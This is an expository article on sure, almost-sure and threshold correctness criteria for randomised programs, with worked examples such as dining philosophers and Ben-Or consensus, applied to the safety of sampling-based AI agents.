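# Almost-sure and worst-case correctness for randomised programs and AI agents

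## What it means for a randomised program to be correct

A randomised program makes some of its choices by chance, for instance by tossing a simulated coin. Chance can make an algorithm faster, and some problems, especially those in which several computers must coordinate, have no solution without it. It also makes correctness harder to define. An ordinary program does the same thing every time it runs on the same input, and it is correct if that behaviour meets its specification. A randomised program has many possible behaviours, so its specification must say how many of them have to be good: all of them, all except a set of probability zero, or all except a set of small probability. The same choice comes up for AI agents, since their language models normally pick each piece of text by a random draw.

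These answers differ even for a very small program. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin until it gets heads, then stops. The chance that it stops at the first toss is 1/2, at the second 1/4, at the third 1/8, and so on, and these chances add up to 1. The program therefore stops with probability one, or "almost surely". But an endless run of tails is also a possible behaviour, because any toss can land tails, and in that run the program never stops. So the claim "the program stops" is false if it must hold for every possible behaviour, but true if it only has to hold with probability one.

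### Runs and temporal specifications

A run is one complete execution of a program. The theory is simpler if every run is an infinite sequence of states. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) therefore uses the convention that an execution that terminates repeats its final state for ever. The coin program has two states, "tossing" and "stopped". If heads first comes up at the third toss, the run is tossing, tossing, tossing, stopped, stopped, and so on. A specification is the set of acceptable runs, and a program without randomness is correct if all its runs belong to that set.

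A temporal specification picks out its set by the order of events. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic, which Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, trace to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. It needs only two operators of its own, "next" and "until", and the other two in common use follow from them. Each operator makes a claim about a position $i$ in a run:

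- "Next $\varphi$" holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$. Example: whenever the alarm sounds, the next state is a shutdown.
- "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" holds at $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some position $j \geq i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$. Example: the door stays locked until a guard opens it.
- "Eventually $\psi$" is short for "true until $\psi$". Example: the coin program eventually stops.
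- "Always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never comes about. Example: at no time do two processes hold the same lock.

The operators can be nested. In "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer", "eventually" is evaluated from the time of each request. "Until" is easy to misuse when translating from English, because it requires its second condition to happen at some point. Take the rule that an agent must never delete a file before making a backup. An agent that neither deletes nor backs up violates the formula "no deletion until backup", but it obeys the rule as most people mean it. The correct formula for that rule is "either no deletion until backup, or never any deletion".

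That extra demand is an instance of the general division between safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider, who credit the underlying idea to Leslie Lamport, call a property a safety property if it forbids some "bad thing". Whenever a run violates such a property, some finite beginning of the run has no continuation that satisfies it. Mutual exclusion (two processes never use a shared resource at once) and first-come-first-served are examples. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Termination is the standard example. The coin program can still stop after a million tails, so no finite observation can show that it violates termination.

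Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one of each. For example, "no deletion until backup" combines the safety property "no deletion comes before a backup" with the liveness property "a backup eventually happens". To prove the general result for a property $P$, let $\bar P$ contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into $P$. This is a safety property. Let $L$ contain the runs that are in $P$ or outside $\bar P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is exactly $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because if a finite beginning cannot be continued into $P$, all its continuations are outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$. The split is useful because the two parts call for different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every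 step. To prove liveness, one must show that the program cannot postpone the required event forever.

### Probabilities for infinite runs

The standard model of a randomised program is a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, an initial distribution $p_0$ for the starting state, and a fixed probability $p_{uw}$ of moving from state $u$ to state $w$, regardless of how the program reached $u$. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. In the coin program, "tossing" leads back to "tossing" or to "stopped" with probability 1/2 each, and "stopped" leads to itself with probability 1.

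Individual infinite runs are a poor place to start counting, since they often have probability zero, all of them. If a program tosses its coin for ever, whatever sequence comes up had probability zero beforehand, and it came up all the same. "Probability zero" cannot mean "impossible" here. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis follow the usual way round this and assign probabilities to finite beginnings first. Write $C(x_0x_1\ldots x_n)$ for the set of all runs that begin with the states $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_n$. Its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the way:

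$$P(C(x_0x_1\ldots x_n)) = p_0(x_0)\cdot p_{x_0x_1}\cdot p_{x_1x_2}\cdots p_{x_{n-1}x_n}$$

These values uniquely determine the probability of every set of runs that can be built from such beginnings using complements and countable unions. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, showed that the runs satisfying a temporal formula always form such a set, so the probability that a program satisfies the formula is always defined.

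The coin program runs forever only if every flip lands tails. The first $n$ flips all land tails with probability $(1/2)^n$, so the probability of running forever is at most $(1/2)^n$ for every $n$, and must therefore be zero. If the coin is bent and lands heads with probability $h$, the bound becomes $(1-h)^n$, and the probability of running forever is still zero for any $h$ above zero.

### Four criteria

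Often a program is not all chance. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some states leave the next move open, and a strategy is a rule that fills those moves in, possibly with an eye to everything that has happened so far. Once a strategy $\sigma$ is in place, every set of runs has a probability $\Pr^\sigma$ again. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the criteria side by side. For a specification $\varphi$:

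- Sure satisfaction: every run that is possible under $\sigma$ satisfies $\varphi$. The probabilities drop out, and chance counts as an adversary.
- Almost-sure satisfaction: $\Pr^\sigma(\varphi) = 1$.
- Limit-sure satisfaction: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a strategy $\sigma_\varepsilon$ with $\Pr^{\sigma_\varepsilon}(\varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$.
- Threshold satisfaction: $\Pr^\sigma(\varphi) \geq p$ for a stated $p$ below one, such as 0.999.

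Each criterion implies the ones below it in the list. The coin program shows that sure, almost-sure and threshold satisfaction really are different demands:

| Requirement on the coin program | Sure | Almost-sure | Threshold 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never tosses again after heads | yes | yes | yes |
| It eventually stops | no | yes | yes |
| It stops within ten tosses | no | no | yes (probability 1023/1024, about 0.9990) |
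| It stops within nine tosses | no | no | no (probability 511/512, about 0.9980) |

The table omits limit-sure satisfaction because the coin program contains no choices, and with only one strategy, a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to one must equal one. Even when there are choices, limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction usually agree. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018) note in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* that the two coincide in Markov decision processes for parity conditions, which can express every linear temporal formula. They can differ when a second requirement must hold surely at the same time.

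A small change to the coin program separates limit-sure from almost-sure correctness. Suppose the program may quit before any toss, must stop on every possible run, and should see heads first if at all possible. A strategy that quits after $n$ tails always stops and misses heads with probability $(1/2)^n$, which can be made arbitrarily small by increasing $n$. No strategy brings this probability to zero, because a program that stops on every run must quit after some finite number of tails, and that many tails in a row has positive probability. Seeing heads is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. Gaba and Chatterjee and Piterman prove that the same separation occurs for much wider classes of requirement.

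A designer can mix criteria by requiring one condition to hold on every run and another only with probability one. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a system that must visit state c or state d infinitely often and should visit d only finitely often. One can think of c as the normal outcome, which each attempt produces with probability 1/2, and of d as a fallback that is always available. Their strategy works in rounds. In round $i$ it attempts c often enough to succeed with probability above $1 - 2^{-i}$, and if all those attempts fail it goes to d once. Every run then visits c or d in every round, so the first condition holds surely. The probabilities of needing the fallback have a finite sum, so with probability one the system visits d only finitely many times. A run that falls back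 to d in every round remains possible. No strategy can exclude it while keeping the sure guarantee, and the strategy that comes closest needs unlimited memory because it has to keep track of the round number.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

For a randomised program, correct "in the worst case" can mean any of three things, and the same program can satisfy one but not another.

They may mean the worst case over the coin tosses. A program is then surely correct if it still does what it should when every random choice goes as badly as it can. The coin program is not surely correct, because the worst tosses keep it running for ever.

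They may mean the worst case over the scheduler. When several processes run at once, something has to determine which of them moves next, and the program's author usually neither controls this nor knows its odds. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis model the scheduler as a function from the history of a run to the next move. It may depend on every past toss, but not on tosses still to come. For a concurrent program they define correctness as

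$$P_u(\varphi) = 1 \quad \text{for every scheduler } u.$$

So the almost-sure criterion for concurrent programs already contains a worst case. The scheduler is an opponent and the coins are not.

Suppose that before each toss of the coin program a scheduler supplies either a fair coin or a biased one that lands heads one time in ten. The program still stops almost surely under every scheduler, since the chance of $n$ tails in a row is at most $0.9^n$. But the chance of stopping within ten tosses falls from 0.999 with the fair coin to about 0.65 if the scheduler always supplies the biased one. Hart and Sharir study this kind of quantity in *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) and call it the worst-case probability of termination. If the scheduler may also withhold the coin, it can make the program wait forever, and the worst-case probability drops to zero. Much of the theory therefore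 allows only fair schedulers, which give every process infinitely many turns.

Schedulers and strategies both make the choices that are not left to chance. The designer chooses the strategy, so one good strategy is enough, but the environment controls the scheduler, so the program must be correct under every possible one. Chatterjee and Piterman study systems with both kinds of choice, where almost-sure satisfaction means that there is a single strategy under which the specification holds with probability one against every opposing strategy.

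Finally, "worst case" may refer to the inputs, as it does in most of the theory of algorithms. If the coin's chance of heads $h$ is itself an input, the program stops almost surely for every $h$ above zero. But no fixed time limit works for all these inputs, because a small enough $h$ makes the program likely to exceed it. Lengál, Lin and colleagues, in *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems*, combine almost-sure termination with worst-case scheduling and input size. They require protocols to terminate with probability one for every number of processes and against adversarial schedulers.

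From here on, "worst-case correctness" on its own means correctness for every possible outcome of the random choices (sure satisfaction). For the other two meanings, we write "under every scheduler" and "for every input".

### Where the criterion came from

Probability one became the standard notion of correctness for randomised programs in the early 1980s. In *Reasoning with time and chance* (1982), Lehmann and Shelah extended linear temporal logic to random events, with formulas that can express only probability one. They recommended the logic for properties that do not depend on the exact odds of the program's random draws. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli added a scheduler in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (1983). For systems with finitely many states, they found necessary and sufficient conditions for processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely under any fair schedule.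 These conditions depend only on which transitions exist. Vardi then introduced a Markov chain with extra states at which a scheduler moves. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis adopted this model, and their 1995 paper states the criterion in its now common form, which requires almost all runs of the program to satisfy the specification, under every scheduler if the program is concurrent.

These papers do not require correctness on every run, because any problem that a randomised program solves on every run can also be solved without randomness. To see this, replace each of the program's coin tosses with the fixed answer "heads". Every run of the new program is a possible run of the old one, so the new program is also correct, and it no longer uses chance. A designer who turns to randomness because no deterministic program solves the problem therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee, and correctness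 with probability one is the smallest concession. Even with that concession, some problems remain unsolvable. Hart and colleagues also proved that no fully symmetric protocol, randomised or not, can guarantee both that two processes never enter a critical section together and that none waits for ever.

### AI agents as randomised programs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text in its context window, the stretch of recent text it can take into account, and the surrounding software draws the next token from that distribution. With the model's parameters fixed, this process is a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window, as *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) sets out. The chain is finite but has too many states to list. *Memory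 as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number at about $T^K$ for a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, which is $10^{5000}$ for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of only 1,000. The paper argues that the effective number is far smaller, because grammar and sense allow few continuations of any given phrase. That is a fair point about typical text, but it is less reassuring about correctness, because the strange contexts that such an estimate leaves out may be the ones in which a model misbehaves.

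An agent is such a model connected to tools, so that some of its tokens run commands, send messages or change files. A state of the system consists of the contents of the window and everything outside it that the agent can read or affect. The model's draws are the coin tosses, and the task and the files the agent starts with are the inputs. The scheduler's moves are the messages users send along the way, the results tools return and the order in which parallel processes finish. A developer can instead assign probabilities to the users' behaviour, which turns the system into a plain Markov chain. Any guarantee then covers only users who behave with those probabilities, which excludes anyone trying to make the agent fail.

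Sure satisfaction is a strict standard for the model on its own, because the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, the model can output any string, so it does not surely satisfy a specification that some string would violate.

Almost-sure satisfaction is hardly weaker than worst-case satisfaction if the agent must stop after a fixed number of steps. Such an agent makes finitely many draws, each from a finite list, so the probability of every possible run is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which may be tiny but is not zero. Limiting the coin program to ten tosses likewise raises its probability of failure from zero to 1/1024, the probability of ten tails in a row.

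## Deciding which requirements may be relaxed to probability one

A program that satisfies a safety property with probability one also satisfies it on every possible run, even if its runs never end. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that a violation shows up after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. Relaxing a requirement to probability one therefore weakens it only for liveness properties.

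### Safety properties and deadlines

Assume that every random choice is among finitely or countably many options, each with positive probability. Suppose that some possible run violates a safety property. By the definition of safety, the run has a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the property. The probability of this beginning is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The program therefore violates the property with positive probability and does not satisfy it almost surely.

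Adding a scheduler makes no difference. For a given scheduler, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use the same product, with a factor of 1 for each move the scheduler makes, so the result is still positive. The size of the probabilities doesn't matter either. Chatterjee and colleagues compute safe strategies by treating the random choices as an opponent's moves and looking only at which transitions are possible. An engineer can check a randomised program's safety properties in the same way, with tools built for ordinary programs.

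The proof does not work for liveness. The coin program's endless run of tails violates "the program eventually stops", but no finite beginning of that run does, and the whole run has probability zero. Other liveness violations can have positive probability, so almost-sure liveness always needs its own proof. For example, a program that enters an endless loop whenever its first toss is tails fails to stop half the time.

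Alpern and Schneider's decomposition splits a property $P$ that mixes safety and liveness into a safety part $\bar P$ and a liveness part $L$, and relaxing $P$ to probability one relaxes only $L$. If $P$ has probability one, then so do $\bar P$ and $L$, since both contain $P$. Because $\bar P$ is a safety property, it must then hold on every possible run. Conversely, if $\bar P$ holds on every run and $L$ on almost every run, $P$ has probability one. For example, a program that almost surely satisfies "no deletion until backup" never deletes before the backup on any run, though it may have runs, of total probability zero, on which it waits for the backup for ever.

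A liveness requirement with a fixed deadline becomes a safety requirement. The lecture course *Verification*, by Finkbeiner, Faymonville and Gerke, lists "the program terminates within 31 computational steps" among apparent liveness properties, then reclassifies it as safety because a run that has not terminated after 31 steps has already violated it. So a deadline that is met almost surely is met on every run. If some run can miss it, the program misses it with positive probability, and the designer has to say how large a probability is acceptable.

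Chatterjee and colleagues describe a card game in which a player can guarantee safety on every run, but liveness only with probability one. Someone has removed one card from a standard deck, and the player must name it. She may look at the top card as often as she likes, and after each look the dealer shuffles it back in. The game ends when she guesses, and she loses if she never does. She can win with probability one by waiting until she has seen 51 different cards and then naming the missing one. This strategy never produces a wrong guess. On some runs one of the 51 cards never turns up and she waits for ever, but these runs have total probability zero. If she must guess by the thousandth look, the chance that she still has not seen all 51 cards is about one in eight million.

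In a variant of the game, the deck has one duplicate card, which the player must name. However many times she looks, the card she has seen most often may not be the duplicate, so any guess has a positive probability of being wrong. She can make that probability as small as she likes by looking more times, but not zero. The game is therefore limit-sure winning but not almost-sure winning, which is possible because she does not know which of 52 decks she faces.

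In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, relaxing a safety requirement to probability one makes it no easier to satisfy. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide when the requirement is to stay within a set of allowed states. Let $n$ be the number of states and $\alpha$ the smallest positive transition probability. If no strategy is safe on every run, then under any strategy there is a probability of at least $\alpha^n$ of leaving the allowed set within $n$ steps. A better strategy can reduce the probability of failure, but not below $\alpha^n$.

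### Continuous random draws

The theorem fails if a program can draw from a continuum. Suppose a program draws a real number uniformly between 0 and 1 and crashes if the number is exactly 1/2. "The program never crashes" is a safety property, and it holds with probability one because the probability of drawing any single real number is zero. But the program can draw 1/2, so the property does not hold on every run. The proof does not apply because the finite beginning of the crashing run, which includes the draw, has probability zero.

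This matters for mathematical models with continuous noise, such as a model of a robot's position. It matters less for software, because a digital computer draws from a finite list. A common kind of random number generator returns one of $2^{53}$ equally spaced fractions, including 1/2, so the program draws 1/2 and crashes with probability $2^{-53}$, about one in nine quadrillion. That is negligible for most purposes, but it is not zero, and it will matter over enough draws.

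### The dining philosophers

Computer scientists wanted the almost-sure criterion for coordination problems that no deterministic program solves. Any randomised program for such a problem fails on some run. If the program is correct with probability one, the failing runs cannot violate the safety part of the specification and can only postpone a required event for ever.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, gave the first example, using a puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat, can lift only one at a time, and cannot take one out of a neighbour's hand. Lehmann and Rabin add that the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. They require at least freedom from deadlock, which means that if someone is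 hungry, someone eventually eats. They treat the scheduler, which decides who acts next, as an opponent because they think a designer should assume "that the worst is certain".

No deterministic program can meet these demands. If the scheduler goes round the table, allowing each philosopher one action per round, they all make the same move in the first round, because they start in the same state and follow the same program. If that move is to reach for a chopstick, they all reach to the same side, so no two reach for the same one. They therefore end the round in identical states, and the same thing happens in every later round. If one philosopher ever held two chopsticks at the end of a round, all of them would, but there are only as many chopsticks as philosophers, so nobody eats. With the obvious program "lift the left one, then the right one", everyone soon holds a left chopstick and waits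 for ever.

Lehmann and Rabin break the symmetry by having each hungry philosopher toss a coin:

1. Choose left or right with equal probability.
2. Wait until the chopstick on that side is down, and lift it.
3. If the other chopstick is down, lift it as well, eat, and put both down.
4. Otherwise put the first chopstick down and go back to step 1.

The proof that somebody eats relies on neighbours who choose opposite directions. Suppose Plato sits to the left of Aristotle, Plato has chosen left and Aristotle has chosen right. Each will reach for the chopstick between them only after picking up his other one. Lehmann and Rabin show that from such a position, with probability at least 1/2, one of the two eats within two further tosses or else stops picking up chopsticks. In an endless deadlock, everyone almost surely keeps picking up chopsticks and such positions almost surely recur infinitely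 often, so the probability that none of them leads to a meal is zero. This holds for every fair scheduler, though fairness matters only for liveness, not safety.

Deadlock remains possible. If the scheduler goes round the table and every philosopher chooses left every time, they all lift their left chopsticks, find the right ones taken, put the left ones down and start again. For five philosophers, the probability of this is 1/32 in each round of tosses, and the probability that it continues forever is zero. But no sequence of tosses can let two philosophers hold the same chopstick, because each philosopher checks that a chopstick is down and lifts it in a single uninterruptible action. *Proving time bounds for randomized distributed algorithms* therefore states that the algorithm ensures exclusive possession, and that it ensures progress with probability 1.

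The almost-sure guarantee is only that some philosopher eats. Lehmann and Rabin show that a particular philosopher may still starve under this algorithm, and they give another in which every hungry philosopher almost surely eats. The guarantee also depends on the philosophers sitting in a ring. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* describes a different seating arrangement in which a scheduler can trap the philosophers in an endless cycle without a meal, with probability 1/4 at its first attempt.

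Lehmann and Rabin argue that theorems about unending runs apply in practice, because a system that runs for hours performs many millions of actions. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the chance of a long wait shrinks. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a tool that computes such probabilities, reports a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If a hungry philosopher never waits more than one time unit for a turn, someone eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. The bound applies again after each 13-unit period without a meal, so the chance of no meal in $k$ periods is at most $(7/8)^k$. This falls below 0.001 after 52 periods, or 676 time units. Lehmann and Rabin suppose that a philosopher acts about once a millisecond, which makes 676 time units less than a second, so their argument holds up well for this algorithm.

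### Consensus when a process may crash

In the consensus problem, several processes each start with the value 0 or 1 and must settle on one value by exchanging messages. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, divide the specification into two safety properties and a liveness property. The safety properties are agreement, which means that no two processes decide differently, and validity, which means that the chosen value was some process's starting value. The liveness property is termination, which means that every process that does not crash eventually decides.

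Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one process may crash and messages may take arbitrarily long. The other processes cannot distinguish a crashed process from a slow one. A process that waits for a missing message may wait for ever, and one that goes ahead may decide differently from the sender. In the proof, the scheduler times the messages so that both decisions remain possible indefinitely. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists the ways later work has got round this result, including randomness, timing assumptions and failure detectors.

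The result was already known before its journal publication, and Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, answered it with a randomised protocol. It has $N$ processes, of which at most $t$ may crash, with $t$ less than $N/2$. In each round a process does the following:

1. It sends its current value to everyone as a report and waits for $N-t$ reports. It cannot safely wait for more, because $t$ processes may have crashed.
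2. If more than $N/2$ of the reports contain the same value $v$, it sends everyone a proposal for $v$. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
3. It waits for $N-t$ proposals. If more than $t$ of them are for $v$, it decides $v$. If at least one is for $v$, it adopts $v$ as its current value. If all are blank, it tosses a coin for its new value.

Agreement follows from a counting argument. Two processes cannot propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs matching reports from more than half the processes, so some process would have to report both values. A process that decides $v$ has received at least $t+1$ proposals for $v$. Every other process that completes the round misses at most $t$ proposals, so it receives at least one of these and adopts $v$. In the next round all reports and proposals are for $v$, and every process still running decides $v$. This argument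 doesn't depend on the probabilities of the coin tosses, so agreement holds on every run. Validity also holds on every run, because if all processes start with the same value, they decide it in the first round.

Only termination needs luck. If the tosses keep splitting the processes between 0 and 1, the protocol can go on for ever. Aguilera and Toueg consider the rounds in pairs and show that, whatever the scheduler does, some outcome of the tosses in each pair leaves all processes with the same value. A pair involves at most $2N$ tosses, so this outcome has probability at least $2^{-2N}$. The chance of no decision after $k$ pairs, and the round that follows them, is therefore at most

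$$(1-2^{-2N})^k,$$

which goes to zero as $k$ grows. It may do so slowly. For five processes the guaranteed chance per pair is 1/1024, and for twenty it is about one in a trillion. These figures are only lower bounds, but Ben-Or also warns that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, though it stays constant if $t$ grows no faster than the square root of $N$. A user who needs an answer by a certain time cannot rely on the words "terminates with probability one".

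Ben-Or's theorem applies the phrase "with probability 1" to all its claims, including agreement. This is harmless because, by the safety theorem, if agreement has probability one, it holds on every run. Aguilera and Toueg apply the phrase only to termination, so an engineer can see that termination is the property a bad random number generator could break. In their example of such a failure, all processes share one coin and so always get the same result. If at least a third of the processes may crash, a scheduler that sees everything can then prevent termination with probability at least 1/2, even though a shared coin might be expected to make the protocol finish sooner. Agreement still holds because its proof does not depend on the coins.

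### Agents that sample from a language model

A language model assigns a score $z_i$ to each token $i$, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive setting that controls how strongly sampling favours high scores. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every $p_i$ is positive. An agent that samples from the full softmax distribution therefore has a positive probability of writing any harmful command that fits into an episode and that the surrounding software would execute. Training can reduce that probability but cannot make it zero.

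The probability of a forbidden action may be tiny. If the first two tokens of a deletion command have probability 1/10,000 each and the next eight have probability 1/2 each, the whole command has probability about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. The context can change this figure enormously, and for an agent that reads web pages and messages, other people choose much of the context. The theorem doesn't estimate the probability. It only rules out the claim that an agent that can express a forbidden action will almost surely never take it.

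Many systems truncate the distribution before sampling from it. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Suppose the next word of a command is "list" with probability 0.80, "read" with 0.16 and "delete" with 0.04. With $p = 0.95$, top-p sampling keeps "list" and "read", and "delete" becomes impossible. After a message that the disk is full, the probabilities might be 0.60 for "list", 0.30 for "delete" and 0.10 for "read". Top-p sampling then keeps all three words, so "delete" is possible. The safety theorem still applies, since it concerns only runs that are possible under the sampling rule in use. But to show that truncation excludes a bad action, a developer would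 have to check every context the agent can reach.

A hard mask replaces the scores of tokens forbidden by the developer's rule with minus infinity, so the softmax gives them probability zero regardless of the model's original scores. This can support a guarantee, provided the mask covers every way of spelling the forbidden action.

Limited numerical precision also produces zero probabilities. A computer rounds $e^x$ down to zero once $x$ is negative enough (underflow). In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a token whose score, after division by the temperature, is about 104 below the highest one. In the common 16-bit format with a narrow exponent range, a gap of about 17 is enough. The sampler cannot pick a token whose probability has been rounded to zero, but this is a poor basis for a safety claim because the rounding depends on the hardware, the number format and the temperature, and a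 new context can make the token possible again.

### Choosing a criterion for each requirement

Whether a requirement can usefully be relaxed to probability one depends on whether a finite log of the agent's behaviour could prove a violation. If it could, relaxing the requirement makes no difference, because it either holds on every run or fails with positive probability. The designer must then make violations impossible or set a threshold for their probability. If no finite log could prove a violation, almost-sure satisfaction is available as a weaker goal. The designer should split any requirement that combines both kinds before choosing a criterion for each part.

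| Requirement | Can a finite log prove a violation? | Criteria to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file that has no backup | yes | sure, threshold |
| Answer every request within three attempts | yes | sure, threshold |
| Eventually answer every request | no | sure, almost-sure, threshold |

An office agent that manages files might have to meet the requirements in the top and bottom rows of this table. The rule against deleting a file without a backup is a safety property, because a log of one such deletion proves a violation. If the agent samples from the full softmax distribution and can call a delete command freely, it breaks the rule with positive probability, however well it behaves in tests. The designer can replace the command with one that refuses to run unless it finds a backup. If that check is correct and the agent has no other way to delete files, the rule holds on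 every run. Otherwise the designer has to state an acceptable failure rate and measure the agent against it.

The clause about answers is a liveness property, since an answer that has not yet come may still come later. Suppose that each answer requires a call to an outside service, that each call fails with probability 1/10 independently of the others, and that the software retries until a call succeeds. The first $n$ attempts all fail with probability $10^{-n}$, so the agent answers each request almost surely, though not surely. It also answers all requests almost surely, even if they never stop coming, because a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. This result depends on the assumption about the service. If the service might shut down permanently, the clause fails with positive probability.

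If users will not wait indefinitely, the designer might allow three attempts per request. The agent then fails all three attempts on one request in a thousand. Unlike with failures of probability zero, the chance of at least one such failure grows with the number of requests, reaching about 63 percent over 1,000 requests. A threshold of 0.999 is therefore ambiguous until the designer says whether it applies to a single request or to a whole year's work.

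## Checking a program with finitely many states

A computer can decide whether a program with finitely many states satisfies a temporal specification almost surely by model checking, which searches a graph of the program's states instead of running the program. For example, an agent might repeat a task until it succeeds or breaks the system for good. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, fails harmlessly with probability 0.099, and breaks the system with probability 0.001. This is a Markov chain with three states, "trying", "done" and "broken", and the agent never leaves the last two. The specification is that the agent eventually reaches "done".

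Let $q$ be the probability of success from "trying". The agent succeeds either at its first attempt or after a harmless failure that puts it back where it started, so

$$q = 0.9 + 0.099\,q, \qquad q = \frac{0.9}{0.901} \approx 0.9989.$$

Success is therefore not almost sure, and the agent breaks the system in one run out of 901. More retries soon add little. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, three attempts with probability 0.9979, and an unlimited number with probability 0.9989.

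### The procedure for a Markov chain

The three-state chain is small enough to solve by hand. For larger programs and more complicated specifications there is a general procedure:

1. Translate the specification into a deterministic automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one program state at a time and always has exactly one possible next state. Its acceptance condition lists which automaton states must, or must not, recur infinitely often.
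2. Form the product of the program and the automaton. Each product state pairs a program state with the automaton state that the run so far has led to. The transition probabilities are those of the program.
3. Find the bottom strongly connected components of the product. These are groups of states in which every state can reach every other and which no transition leaves.
4. Test whether each component that the program can reach is accepting, which means that a run visiting all its states infinitely often meets the acceptance condition. The program satisfies the specification almost surely if and only if all of them are accepting.

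For "eventually done", the automaton needs two states, "not yet" and "seen". It switches to "seen" when the program reaches "done", stays there, and accepts if it visits "seen" infinitely often. The product's three reachable states are "trying, not yet", "done, seen" and "broken, not yet". The last two are bottom components, and "broken, not yet" is not accepting, so the agent does not satisfy the specification with probability 1. The probability that it does is the probability of ending up in an accepting component, which is the 0.9989 found above.

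The automaton adds little here, because the program's own state already shows whether it has succeeded. It is more useful when a specification depends on the past. If the agent must succeed within three attempts, for example, the automaton has to count them, because the state "trying" doesn't record how many the agent has made. The product then contains three copies of "trying", one for each permitted attempt, and another state for runs that have used all three.

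The procedure works because a run of a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use this fact repeatedly, and it holds for the same reason that Ben-Or's protocol terminates. Every state has a path to some bottom component, so in each period of $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states, the run has at least a fixed positive chance of entering one. It therefore almost surely enters one eventually. Inside a component, the same argument applies to each state, so the run almost surely keeps returning to all of them.

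The automaton has to be deterministic because its state must depend only on what has already happened. A nondeterministic automaton for "from some point on, the program sends no more messages" can guess when the program has sent its last message. For a random program, whether that guess is right depends on future tosses, so the product would no longer be a Markov chain.

### Cycles with and without an exit

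A stricter test on the same product checks sure satisfaction. The program fails if it can reach any cycle that violates the specification when repeated for ever. The retry agent has two such cycles. In one it stays in "broken", and in the other it stays in "trying" and fails harmlessly every time. An ordinary model checker may report either as a counterexample. The almost-sure check ignores the cycle at "trying", because a run leaves it with probability one, and rejects the agent only because of "broken".

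Now suppose an engineer makes the breaking failure harmless, so that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to another attempt. Then "done" is the only bottom component, so the agent succeeds almost surely. It still does not succeed surely, because the cycle at "trying" remains. As with the bent coin, the agent would succeed almost surely at any positive success rate, even one in a million.

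As the safety theorem implies, the two checks always agree for a safety property, because a violation sends the automaton to a rejecting state that it never leaves.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

The almost-sure check depends only on which transitions are possible. Replacing 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 with other positive probabilities doesn't change the graph, its components or the verdict. McIver and Morgan (2002), in *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, credit this observation to Vardi. They call a probability "abstract" if one knows only that it is bounded away from zero and one. They prove that, on a finite system, abstract probabilities are enough to decide whether an event eventually happens with probability one.

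This helps engineers who have no good measurements, and it means that a biased coin cannot invalidate an almost-sure guarantee on a finite program. It also means that the agent would still fail the check if better engineering reduced its chance of breaking the system from 0.001 to $10^{-12}$ per attempt. An almost-sure check is therefore of little use for comparing two agents that can both do permanent damage.

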